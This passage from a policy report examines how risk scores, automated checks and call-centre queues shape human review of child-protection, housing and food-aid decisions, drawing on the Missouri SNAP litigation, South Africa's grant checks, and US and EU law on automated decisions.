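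The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30 percent of children with or without it, and seeing it didn't make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. Meeting notes may help explain the difference, because teams with a score talked more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated or uncertain cases. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams effort in piecing together the past, which let them concentrate on the present.

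The trial tested whether seeing a score helps staff, but it could not directly test whether staff do better than software alone, because the law did not allow a group in which software made the decisions. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated that group by ranking the children whose teams had seen no score and assuming that the agency would investigate the top 30 percent. The outcome was known where the ranking matched the staff's decision, and elsewhere the researchers made assumptions that favoured the software. Staff with a score still did slightly better than the simulation, but the difference was within the margin of error.

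In the simulation, following the ranking alone would have sent investigators to significantly more low-income children (those whose families received food aid) than staff chose without a score. There was no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm more than staff did with the score. One would expect this if poor families' fuller records inflate their scores, though the trial can't show that records are the reason.

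The evidence that the score also reduced inequalities in harm is weaker. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a fault in how their statistical software handled the test. The corrected estimates still point to smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In Douglas County, also in Colorado, a score had much less effect. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score, and found that a high score had changed only two decisions. Caseworkers accepted a score without question when it matched their view and explained it away when it didn't, for instance by saying that it gave too much weight to old history.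 They were sometimes right about that, but they never raised the same doubts about a score they agreed with.

The timing of the score may explain part of the difference. Caseworkers in Douglas County saw it after discussing the report and making an initial decision, so it mostly confirmed or contradicted that decision. Teams in the other county saw it before deciding. Forming a view first, as in the compromise suggested earlier for fraud checks, protects a reviewer from deferring to the software, but it can also lead her to defend that view. The two counties differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess, though an agency could test it.

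### Scoring people for scarce housing

Many American cities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people to help first. Points are added up for answers on topics including health, drug use, time spent homeless and experience of violence. The version for single adults has a maximum of 17 points, and a score of 8 or more usually puts someone forward for permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with services attached. Los Angeles used the VI-SPDAT for years, then replaced it with a shorter questionnaire. University researchers designed the new one using data on what later happened to homeless people, and it gives more weight to the answers most closely linked to later harm.

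Better weights don't help if the answers are wrong. A man who hides his addiction from a stranger will get a low score under either system, while an outreach worker who has known him for months may know about it. This kind of information made screeners useful in child protection. In housing, however, using it to help one person disadvantages someone else.

Restoring a benefit to someone entitled to it costs the government money, but when a reviewer moves a homeless person up the housing list, the person just above the cut-off can lose a home. Suppose 100 people are waiting for 20 flats, and ten who miss out because their scores are too low would be in the top 20 if they had answered honestly. The list then gives ten flats to the right people and ten to people with less need.

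Now suppose that four of the ten have caseworkers who know them well and ask for a review. The reviewer moves them up, displacing the four lowest-ranked people in the top 20. The review has helped, because fourteen flats now go to the right people instead of ten. But the other six remain homeless, although their need is just as great, because nobody asked for a review of their cases. If the four had merely had persuasive caseworkers and no greater need than the people they displaced, the review would have reassigned four flats without improving the allocation.

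*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which child welfare workers got around a tool they distrusted by adjusting what they entered. Caseworkers who want their homeless clients housed have a reason to do the same. One who does may be correcting a bad score, but if they all do it, the scores become meaningless and people without a caseworker fall in the ranking.

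Review on request is therefore a poor safeguard here, because the person who drops out of the top 20 may never learn that he was in it, and so can't object. It would be fairer for the agency to review everyone within a few points of the cut-off, on either side, and to have someone other than the client's own caseworker compare them. That would still leave 80 people without a flat. As Moon and colleagues note, an accurate prediction doesn't deliver a service when there are too few homes.

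Child protection has a milder form of the same problem. Allegheny investigated about 45 percent of discretionary reports before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, so choosing to visit one family usually meant passing over another.

### When disagreement is useful

Staff did best in these studies when they had information the score left out. In Colorado that was the new allegation, and in Allegheny it was the call and the correct records. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles chatbot experiment, who couldn't look anything up or speak to anyone, did much worse. An agency could preserve this advantage by keeping some information out of the score, as the Colorado county did, but the advantage may not last. Those scores come from fairly simple statistical models that can't read a report, whereas a language model can. Moon and colleagues found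 that a language model could track progress in a Canadian agency's case notes but missed developments that called for a social worker's judgement. They used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models could do now.

Staff also have to know what the score leaves out. The Colorado trial's organisers trained teams with examples in which following the score would be wrong, such as a family with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that its screeners told interviewers they didn't know which data the tool used, and that some reran it with slightly different details to find out. The screeners who caught the wrong scores had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired since then would do as well. This matters because turnover is high,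 and an agency could test it by having new staff handle some reports without a score.

Staff also need to be free to disagree with a score, whether it is high or low. Some Allegheny screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of rejecting its advice. The supervisor-approval rule adds to that work only when a screener wants to leave a high-scoring family alone. A county worried about missing a child in danger may reasonably accept this, but a benefits agency that copied the rule for fraud flags would make false positives the hardest errors to correct.

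Finally, staff need to find out when they were wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that before Allegheny had the tool, its screeners heard almost nothing about what happened to the families they had investigated or turned away, except in rare cases when a child died. Screeners who hear only about deaths will learn to investigate more, without finding out which investigations were unnecessary.

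## Reaching a person: interviews, telephone queues and appeals

The child protection staff in those studies already had a family's case in front of them, but a claimant who wants an official to look at her case has to reach one first. In 2023 Missouri refused almost 60,000 applications for food aid, including renewals, because the applicant had not completed an interview. Some of those applicants had spent hours on the telephone trying to get one.

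### Missouri's compulsory interview

SNAP applicants must speak to an official before they receive food aid, and usually again when they renew. In the interview, a caseworker can explain how the programme defines a household, ask about things the form missed and tell the applicant which documents to send.

Under federal rules, the agency normally schedules the interview. Missouri had a waiver that let it instead send applicants a letter telling them to ring its call centre within five days, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri explains in *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024). If no interview had taken place after 30 days, software refused the application, however often the applicant had rung. The decision was solely automated, and it depended on whether the applicant had managed to speak to a person.

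The telephone system also limited who could wait. Once the queue reached a set length, the system estimated how long a new caller would wait and added two hours. If the result ran past closing time, it played a recorded message and hung up. In the first half of 2023 the lines were open until 6 p.m., but the system routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m. In July it cut off 64,053 calls to the interview line, and callers who got through waited more than fifty minutes on average. By then the state had changed the message to suggest alternatives such as its website, and it described the calls as "redirected" instead of "deflected".

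The state also called applicants, but most got only one call, the day after their application was registered. Applicants who answered could still be put on hold. If they pressed 2 to say they didn't have time to talk, the system never called them again. Applicants could book a telephone appointment, but Missouri had only 15 slots an hour statewide, and callers didn't hear about them until they were in the queue.

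Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and a chronic lung disease, had no internet access and no reliable transport. In January 2022 she paid a relative to drive her to a state office, where she handed in her application for food aid and asked to be interviewed on the spot. Staff told her to expect a call. When it came, nobody was on the line. She called back, was told that 472 people were ahead of her, and waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day 692 people were ahead of her. In February the state refused her application because she had not been interviewed. She got her interview, and then her food aid, only after she sued.

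### How a queue produces refusals

Missouri's social services department had 200 to 300 call-centre staff, who split their time between the interview line and other work. It estimated it would need about 400 on the interview line alone to answer 80 percent of calls within two minutes, the standard for private call centres. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses call records from the lawsuit to examine how staffing, call length and the frequency of renewals together determine who gets through.

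The usual formula for staffing a call centre, Erlang A, assumes that a caller who hangs up will not ring back. That may be true of someone ringing a shop, but a person who needs food aid will probably try again, so a long queue today adds to tomorrow's calls. Daw and colleagues instead assume that most callers who hang up will ring again.

Their model has these main quantities:

- *λ* is the number of new households that start ringing each day.
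- *c* is the number of staff answering calls.
- *μ*₊ is the number of interviews each of them successfully completes in a day. Some other calls end with the caller having to ring back, for instance because a document is missing.
- *δ* is the rate at which enrolled households come up for renewal, and *γ* is the rate at which they leave the programme.
- *θ* is the rate at which waiting callers hang up. It has three parts, for people who ring back within hours, people who ring back days later and people who never do.

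When there are too few staff, the model settles into a steady state in which the number of households that give up each day is

*λ* − *cμ*₊ × *γ*/(*γ* + *δ*).

Suppose ten staff each take 20 calls a day, at 27 minutes a call, and 16 of the 20 end in a completed interview. Together they complete 160 interviews a day. Households renew every six months, three times on average before leaving, so three in four completed interviews lead to another later. That makes 120 renewals a day. With 60 new households, 180 need an interview each day, so 20 give up. The formula gives the same answer: 60 − 160 × ¼ = 20.

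The centre's telephones are much busier than these figures suggest. If nine in ten callers who hang up try again, those 20 lost households imply 200 abandoned calls a day. The centre would then receive 400 calls a day, half of them abandoned.

Getting everyone through would also create more work, because more households would be enrolled and have to renew. Demand would settle at 240 interviews a day. The table compares three ways of meeting it.

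| Change | Interviews needed each day | Interviews staff can complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 160 |
| Five more staff | 240 | 240 |
| Calls of 18 minutes instead of 27 | 240 | 240 |
| Renewal once a year instead of twice | 150 | 160 |

The formula doesn't include *θ*, so callers' patience has no effect on how many households lose out. If callers were half as likely to give up for good, the queue would be twice as long, but 20 households would still drop out each day. Telling applicants to keep trying can help one get ahead of another, but it doesn't produce more interviews.

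At one Missouri call centre with 52 staff, about 2,930 calls came in on a typical day, and Daw and colleagues estimate that only about 623 were from new applicants. The rest came from people who were renewing, had to follow up an earlier call or had hung up before. To bring the average wait below a minute, the centre would need 194 staff according to their model and 125 according to Erlang A, the standard formula. Daw and colleagues also report that Erlang A can fall short by as much as 84 percent, but that figure comes from a centre where the wait was already about four minutes and Erlang A fitted the data very badly. At the centre with the longest average wait, the two methods differed by less than 10 percent.

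The records don't show who was ringing back, so the researchers assumed how patient callers were and tried a range of values. They estimate that the state could meet its target by cutting the length of calls by 75 percent with no extra staff, or by halving it and adding 50 staff. Both estimates are consistent with a centre that needs nearly four times its present capacity. The researchers also say that yearly renewal would be enough by itself. This suggestion depends on their assumption that people renew every six months, whereas the appeals court in the case describes renewal in Missouri as typically annual. It is also hard to reconcile with their own equations, because halving the number of renewals can at most halve the number of interviews needed.

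Daw and colleagues call the result "emergent arbitrariness" because it arose from congestion, not from a faulty rule in the software. This is true of the waiting, but Missouri also had a faulty rule, which automatically refused applications on day 30. The state could have kept an application open whenever its own telephone log showed that the applicant had tried to get through. Applicants would still have had to wait for food aid, but they could have done so without having to reapply.

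### What the courts could fix

The district court ruled against Missouri in May 2024. A year later Judge Douglas Harpool found no progress. In March 2025, callers to the interview line waited almost 50 minutes on average, and the longest wait was more than six hours. The lack of an interview still accounted for about 48 percent of refusals. (The court's orders sometimes call this a share of applications, which would be far worse, but Daw and colleagues read the similar earlier figure as a share of refusals.)

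In *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri then ordered the state to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes and to refuse no more than 20 percent of applications because of a missed interview. It also barred the state from refusing anyone who had made "reasonable attempts". Two calls with more than 15 minutes on hold each would count, as would being cut off more than once, visiting an office or booking an appointment. Applicants would not have had to prove much, because the state's own systems recorded most of these events.

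None of this is in force now. In *Holmes v. Bax*, Shepherd (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court that Missouri had violated the constitutional rights of two applicants, Holmes and Denise Davis. Missouri argued that applicants could ask for a hearing after being refused. The court held that such a hearing came too late for people who needed the money for food, and that giving them real access to an interview would burden the state comparatively little.

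But the court also held that applicants can't sue under the part of the food-aid statute that requires "timely, accurate, and fair service". It threw out the order because Judge Harpool had not considered whether the plaintiffs had another adequate legal remedy, and because he had changed the system for every applicant in Missouri when only a few people had sued. Any new order must go no further than those plaintiffs need.

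At the April hearing, one of the judges suggested a narrow order, with penalties if Missouri disobeyed, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. That would work well for Holmes, but it would not shorten the queue. If the state complied by interviewing her first with the same staff, everyone else would wait slightly longer.

The lawsuit had already shown how much a lawyer's intervention could help. While it was under way, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave the state the names of just over three dozen other people who couldn't get an interview, and the state promptly scheduled one for each. But when one legal aid attorney called the ordinary line for his clients, he was 150th in the queue and waited ninety minutes before the system cut him off. The benefit therefore came from having a direct route to the state's lawyers, which very few applicants had.

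Since October 2026, Missouri has required applicants to provide new documents about their housing, child care and financial resources, according to KOMU 8's *Missouri SNAP recipients to face new verification requirements Oct. 1* (2026). Cunningham (2026), in *As holidays approach, more Missourians are applying for SNAP*, reports that applications have risen while approvals have fallen, and that advocates suspect the paperwork is why approvals fell. Those two trends don't show how many of the people refused were eligible. In the queueing model, the extra documents would probably cause more calls to end without a completed interview, and those callers would rejoin the queue.

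### Whether the form of contact matters

In Los Angeles, about 30 percent of refusals in 2018 and 2019 were procedural denials. Giannella and colleagues studied an experiment there that let applicants ring for an interview at a time that suited them. According to Daw and colleagues' summary of the results, approvals rose by 6 percent and long-term participation by 2 percent.

The experiment is good evidence that the form of contact causes some procedural denials, because it changed how people got an interview, not who was eligible. The effect is modest. If the county would otherwise have approved 50 of every 100 applicants, a 6 percent increase means three more approvals. The long-term effect was smaller, perhaps because some people who were denied under the old arrangement applied again.

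Missouri's written policy was much like that of Los Angeles, with a waiver for "on-demand" interviews that let applicants call when they liked. The difference is whether agency staff answer the calls. A flexible interview spares an applicant from missing an appointment because she is at work, but when the lines are full, it makes her responsible for getting an interview that only the agency can provide. An agency that copied the Los Angeles arrangement without first checking its telephone capacity could easily end up with Missouri's results.

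Cheaper changes can help as well. In Boulder County, Colorado, applicants who got text messages about flexible interviews were 10 percent more likely to complete one than those who got reminders by post, and they did it sooner. Homonoff and Somerville found that people whose renewal interviews came later, leaving less time to reschedule, were less likely to keep their food aid, including people who were eligible. This finding matters because the usual defence of these hurdles is that they mostly put off people who don't qualify. Daw and colleagues cite both studies.

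### An appeal that repeats the check

When a claimant gets past the first stage but receives a wrong decision, an appeal helps her only if it can bring in something the first decision left out.

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. The government estimated the target group at 18.3 million people. The grant now pays R370 a month (about $23), well below the country's food poverty line. Regulations in April 2022 made applications online only. Software checks each applicant against government databases and looks for income in their bank account, and in many cases the regulations treated its result as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

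The bank check could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money that the applicant is holding for someone else. For example, if a man's sister sends him R500 to buy medicine for their mother, the check could count the R500 as his income.

He could appeal, but only online. Whether an appeal could help him depends on what it examines. If it repeats the same check on the same bank statement, it will find the same R500 and refuse him again. If it checks a later month, he may be approved, but a neighbour who receives money for a relative every month would still be refused. Only an appeal that accepts an explanation of the deposit can correct the mistake for both of them. Among 1,000 wrongful refusals like his, a reviewer who accepts explanations and decides 80 percent of cases correctly would leave 200 people wrongly refused, while repeating the check would leave all 1,000.

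Software could also do this review if it let the applicant explain what the R500 was for and accepted a message from the sister as evidence. But someone must first decide that a deposit is not necessarily income, and a system that treats its own bank check as conclusive does not allow for that possibility.

The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022. Wits University attributes the fall to the new application process. Some former recipients may have found work as the lockdowns ended, so the fall does not measure wrongful refusals, but it is large enough to need explaining. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of them unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed,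 and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late August 2026.

### What successful appeals can't tell us

Neither the number of appeals nor their success rate is enough to show whether an agency's decisions are sound. Agencies sometimes cite a low number of appeals as a sign that they are, while critics cite a high success rate as a sign that they aren't. The two invented agencies below each refuse 1,000 people, and for simplicity, every appeal reaches the right result.

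| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 600 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 30 | 30 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 18 | 18 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 62.5 percent | 62.5 percent |
| People who don't appeal | 952 | 952 |
| Share of those people wrongly refused | 7 percent | 60 percent |

Agency A and Agency B have identical appeal statistics, but Agency A is fairly good and Agency B is dreadful. At Agency A, 30 percent of the people with a good case appeal. At Agency B only 5 percent do, perhaps because its letters are unclear or its telephone lines are full. The success rate covers only people who knew they could appeal, thought it was worth the effort and managed it in time. They may have had stronger cases than the rest, or just more help.

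An agency can learn about the people who don't appeal only by rechecking their decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually did this with its fraud findings. Claimants had appealed only about 7 percent of the cases. When staff rechecked the rest, they reversed about 70 percent, so for most of these people, not appealing didn't mean the finding was right.

In Australia, officers spoke to jobseekers facing a penalty whether or not they had complained, and rejected 27 percent of the failures that employment companies had recorded. This figure is a better guide to the error rate among such cases than any appeal statistic, because jobseekers didn't have to start the process. These reviews also helped people who would never have appealed.

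These two cases are unusual, and neither can be used to estimate the error rate in another programme. But they fit an older argument by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Daw and colleagues cite. Mashaw studied disability insurance in the United States and concluded that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. He wanted agencies to monitor all their decisions continuously instead of relying on claimants to find mistakes.

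Comparisons of claimants with and without representatives have a similar selection problem. Represented claimants may win more often because their lawyers are good or because lawyers choose strong cases, and success rates alone can't separate the two. The three dozen Missourians are more convincing evidence, since the same people had failed to get an interview before the lawyers stepped in. But the lawyers won them access, and having their names on a list helped more than any argument about eligibility. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much a lawyer helps at a contested hearing, or how much one would help the low-income taxpayers whose audits closed without an answer.

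### Whether AI can help people appeal

Language models could make appeals much easier to write. A claimant could photograph a refusal letter, ask what it means and get a draft reply with a list of the documents she needs. Someone who finds official letters hard to follow might then appeal instead of giving up.

There is little evidence that an AI tool would help a refused claimant get her money. Vals AI's test of models on food-aid scenarios had only three questions about denials, and it measures the quality of the advice, not how many people act on it or what the agency does with their letters. A useful trial would offer a tool to some refused claimants, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest on how many appealed, how many had their benefits restored and how long it took.

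A better letter would help most where the claimant has a good case but doesn't know what to send. It would have done little for Holmes, whose eligibility Missouri never disputed. It also wouldn't help a South African applicant if the appeal consists only of rereading his bank statement. Denise Davis twice tried to complete her interview through Missouri's online chat, and each time it sent her back to the call centre.

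Making appeals easier could also lengthen the wait for a hearing. Suppose an agency can hear 60 appeals a month and now receives 48. If a free tool raised that to 300, the backlog would grow by 240 a month, and a claimant who joined it after half a year would wait two years for a hearing. Similarly, software that redials a call centre until someone answers would put its first few users ahead of everyone else, but once all callers had it, staff would complete the same number of interviews as before.

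AI might do more good on the agency's side, by answering simple questions and shortening calls so that staff have more time for interviews. Daw and colleagues note that it can't take over the interviews completely, because federal rules reserve eligibility work for certain public employees. In their model, shortening calls by a third helps as much as hiring 50% more staff, as long as the shorter calls still settle the case so that people don't have to call again.

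## What the law promises and to whom

The appeals court in Mary Holmes's case weighed her need for food against what it would cost Missouri to give her an interview. American courts have used this kind of balancing since the 1970s to decide how much procedure the state owes a claimant. Newer laws in Colorado, the European Union, Britain and Canada instead base their protections on the use of software in making decisions. How well any of them protects a claimant depends on what triggers a human review, whether it comes before she loses money, who has to ask for it and which decisions are exempt.

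### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, welfare recipients in New York City could object in writing before officials stopped their payments, but they could appear in person only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled recipients to a hearing first, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while she waited. The agency had to tell her its reasons in advance and let her speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against her. An impartial official then had to decide on the evidence from the hearing. The Court thought written objections were inadequate because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case.

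*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) limited that ruling. George Eldridge had lost his disability insurance, and the Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough for him. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

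Courts don't put numbers on these factors, but they reason roughly that the state owes an extra safeguard if (*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *H* > *C*, where *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the error rates without and with the safeguard, *H* is the harm from an error and *C* is the cost per case. This resembles the earlier dollar test for rationing review, except that *H* can include hunger or eviction.

Even in *Mathews*, the two sides disputed the error rate. They put the share of decisions reversed anywhere from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions they counted. The higher figure covered only appealed decisions, so, like all appeal statistics, it did not measure how often the unappealed ones were wrong.

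The Court distinguished Eldridge from welfare recipients partly because disability insurance does not depend on financial need. On paper, then, poor people have the stronger right, since welfare recipients, unlike people on disability insurance, can demand a hearing before their payments stop. The distinction did not fit Eldridge's own situation. According to the dissent, his family lost their home and furniture, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

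Under today's food-aid rules, much of *Goldberg*'s protection depends on the claimant acting quickly. A state that wants to cut someone's benefits must usually give her at least ten days' notice. If she asks for a hearing within the notice period, she keeps her benefits until the decision. New applicants have no benefits to keep, and a current recipient loses this protection when her certification period ends, which is the time for which the state has approved her. A refusal at renewal can therefore stop the money before any hearing, and Indiana's experience suggests that the people who fail at renewal are often the poorest.

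### Why software weakens the hearing

The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines both decisions. The protections in *Goldberg* work only if the agency can give its reasons and the hearing officer weighs them. If the software keeps no record of which rules and facts it used, the agency can't give its reasons in the notice. And a hearing officer who assumes that the computer is right may not really reconsider.

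Her objection to *Mathews* is about cost. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find out why a program cut a woman's benefit by $3,600 a year. The expense looks absurd for her case alone, but if the same fault had cut the benefits of 1,000 people, they would be losing $3.6 million a year. A court that weighs the cost against one person's loss will refuse an examination that could help all of them. *Mathews* does not require this, since the Court said that judges should consider the general run of cases, but a claimant who appeals alone may be unable to show that others have the same problem.

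Citron also pointed out that programmers can change the law by accident. An agency normally has to publish a new rule and invite comments, and it has to offer a hearing when it decides a case. A programmer who misreads a rule changes it for everyone without either step. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to keep audit trails, publish their code, test it and make hearing officers explain why they relied on it.

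An Idaho case shows that courts can deal with a faulty formula if enough of the people affected sue together. The state used a formula to set yearly Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some people's budgets fell by 20 or 30 percent. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. American Civil Liberties Union lawyers eventually obtained it and learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records for the formula because they contained errors.

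In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and that the state's notices and appeals did not make up for them. The judge ordered the state to test the formula regularly, give people written standards for challenging a budget, and make sure they had a suitable representative. The order addressed several of Citron's concerns, but it came four years after the lawsuit began.

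Gilman argues that individual hearings can't deal with faults on this scale and are "essentially useless when the black box remains closed". She also notes that due process binds only the government, while private vendors now run much of fraud detection. That leaves people unsure whether they can challenge a vendor's part in a decision.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes an explanation of a decision from the evidence needed to contest it. A letter telling our warehouse worker that her income doesn't match her employer's records explains the decision, but to challenge it she also needs the employer's figures and the weeks they cover. Stewart proposes letting people change an input and see whether the result changes. With this option, a claimant in Michigan could have replaced her averaged wages with her actual ones and seen the fraud finding disappear.

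Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. This is weak evidence that access helps people win, because, as Stewart acknowledges, people with strong claims and good lawyers are more likely to get the evidence, and because one person classified all the cases. In six cases against online platforms, the people suing had full access and still lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

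### American rules on staff and software

Federal law requires states to use public employees to interview food aid applicants and decide who is eligible. States must hire these employees under a merit system, which means choosing them for their ability and protecting them from political pressure. For Medicaid, a state can delegate eligibility decisions only to public bodies with similar staff.

This rule is the closest American law comes to providing a human decision-maker from the start, without the claimant having to ask. But it governs who employs the official and doesn't require her to look closely at a case. In Indiana, state staff formally kept the final decision, while IBM's call centres did most of the work that determined it. Missouri's software refused people because they had not had an interview, which only public employees could have conducted. The rule makes it harder to hand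 decisions to a contractor's staff, but it has not stopped software from issuing procedural denials.

In April 2025 the White House's budget office issued separate guidance on AI in federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions about government benefits. Agencies must test these systems before using them, train the staff who oversee them and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal. The memorandum replaced 2024 guidance that had also told agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a person, where practicable.

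An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system if, for example, they would seriously impede critical operations. The agency has to report the waiver, but a claimant can't prevent it. The guidance also applies only to federal bodies such as the Social Security Administration. States decide who gets food aid and Medicaid, so the guidance doesn't cover most of the decisions described so far.

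A New York law signed in December 2024 would have stopped state agencies from using automated systems for public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review. An amendment a few months later reduced the law mainly to an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosures about tools used in employment decisions.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026, and it covers decisions from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay the new law.

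The law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, so an agency can't avoid it merely by having someone approve the output. It covers public benefits, including decisions on eligibility and renewal. A claimant who loses must receive, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. She can then have wrong personal data corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the result, and have enough information to understand the software's output. The reviewer must not simply default to that output.

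That definition is good and close to the conditions for meaningful review set out earlier. But the reviewer need only consider relevant evidence that is "available", and so may not have to make a phone call to find out something new. The claimant can correct the facts behind a score but not the score itself.

Someone whose food aid the state is cutting may have only ten days to ask for a hearing and keep her benefits. The Colorado notice explaining what the software did could arrive after that deadline.

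The right to review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A bank can ask whether a review is worth its cost to the business, but it is unclear what the phrase would mean for a benefits office. If it means comparing the cost of a review with the money at stake, poor people with small claims will be denied review. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 2027 and could use them to rule out this reading.

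Some exemptions remove the cases in which a claimant most needs protection:

- The law excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, including monitoring and controls required by law. An agency could argue that this covers its fraud flags.
- It exempts most decisions by organisations subject to the federal health privacy law. That law's rules count Medicaid as a health plan, so many Medicaid decisions are probably outside too.
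- It binds "a person doing business in Colorado" without saying whether a county benefits office is one. A private contractor clearly is.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises this arrangement because people can't sue over violations. The law covers jobs, housing, lending and insurance as well as benefits, but legislators budgeted only $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the first year, assuming the law would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

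### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit would normally have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision.

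Article 22 of the GDPR gives a bank customer a more definite right to human intervention than it gives a benefit claimant. If a bank relies on the contract or consent exception to refuse someone a loan automatically, that person has the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the automated decision, as it usually would for a welfare agency, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person, and national legislators choose those measures. The Netherlands, for example, allows automated decisions needed for a public task if they do not involve profiling, which means using personal data to predict or assess things about someone.

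The word "solely" creates another gap, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. In that case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data, arguing that the bank had made the decision. But the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so if the court had accepted that argument, she could not have got an explanation from either company.

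The Court ruled that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In this case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose staff confirm 95 percent of the flags they receive, and the override rate would then become legal evidence. This isn't certain, because SCHUFA passed its scores to another company, while an agency may score claimants itself. A flag that leads only to a light check may also affect the person too little for the reasoning to apply.

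In February 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's rights, so the company can't simply refuse to explain, as Idaho did at first.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the present structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft circulating among national governments appeared to have dropped the change. The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The governments then had to negotiate with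 the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### The AI Act and its delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias and override the output. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training, authority and support. Before first using a system, a public body must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it.

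The Act's oversight duties apply before any harm occurs and don't depend on a claimant's request. But they concern the system rather than individual cases, so a supervisor who monitors a dashboard of 10,000 decisions and can switch the software off might satisfy the Act without looking at a single claimant's file. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for decisions to stop a family's income.

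The Act is also meant to exclude simple programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Australia's income averaging, despite the harm it did. The boundary is uncertain, because an official list of AI types added in 2026 includes expert systems, which apply rules to facts much as Avola does in the Netherlands. It is also unclear whether a tool that only selects claims for a check is judging eligibility.

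None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for benefits systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

Operators of systems already in use by that date need to comply only if they change the design significantly, but public authorities' systems must all comply by August 2, 2030. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but because the start date was postponed, a tool introduced in 2027 now qualifies for it. So does another copy of the same unchanged model sold to a different city after December 2027. A claimant could therefore be subject to a system for almost three years before the oversight duties apply to it.

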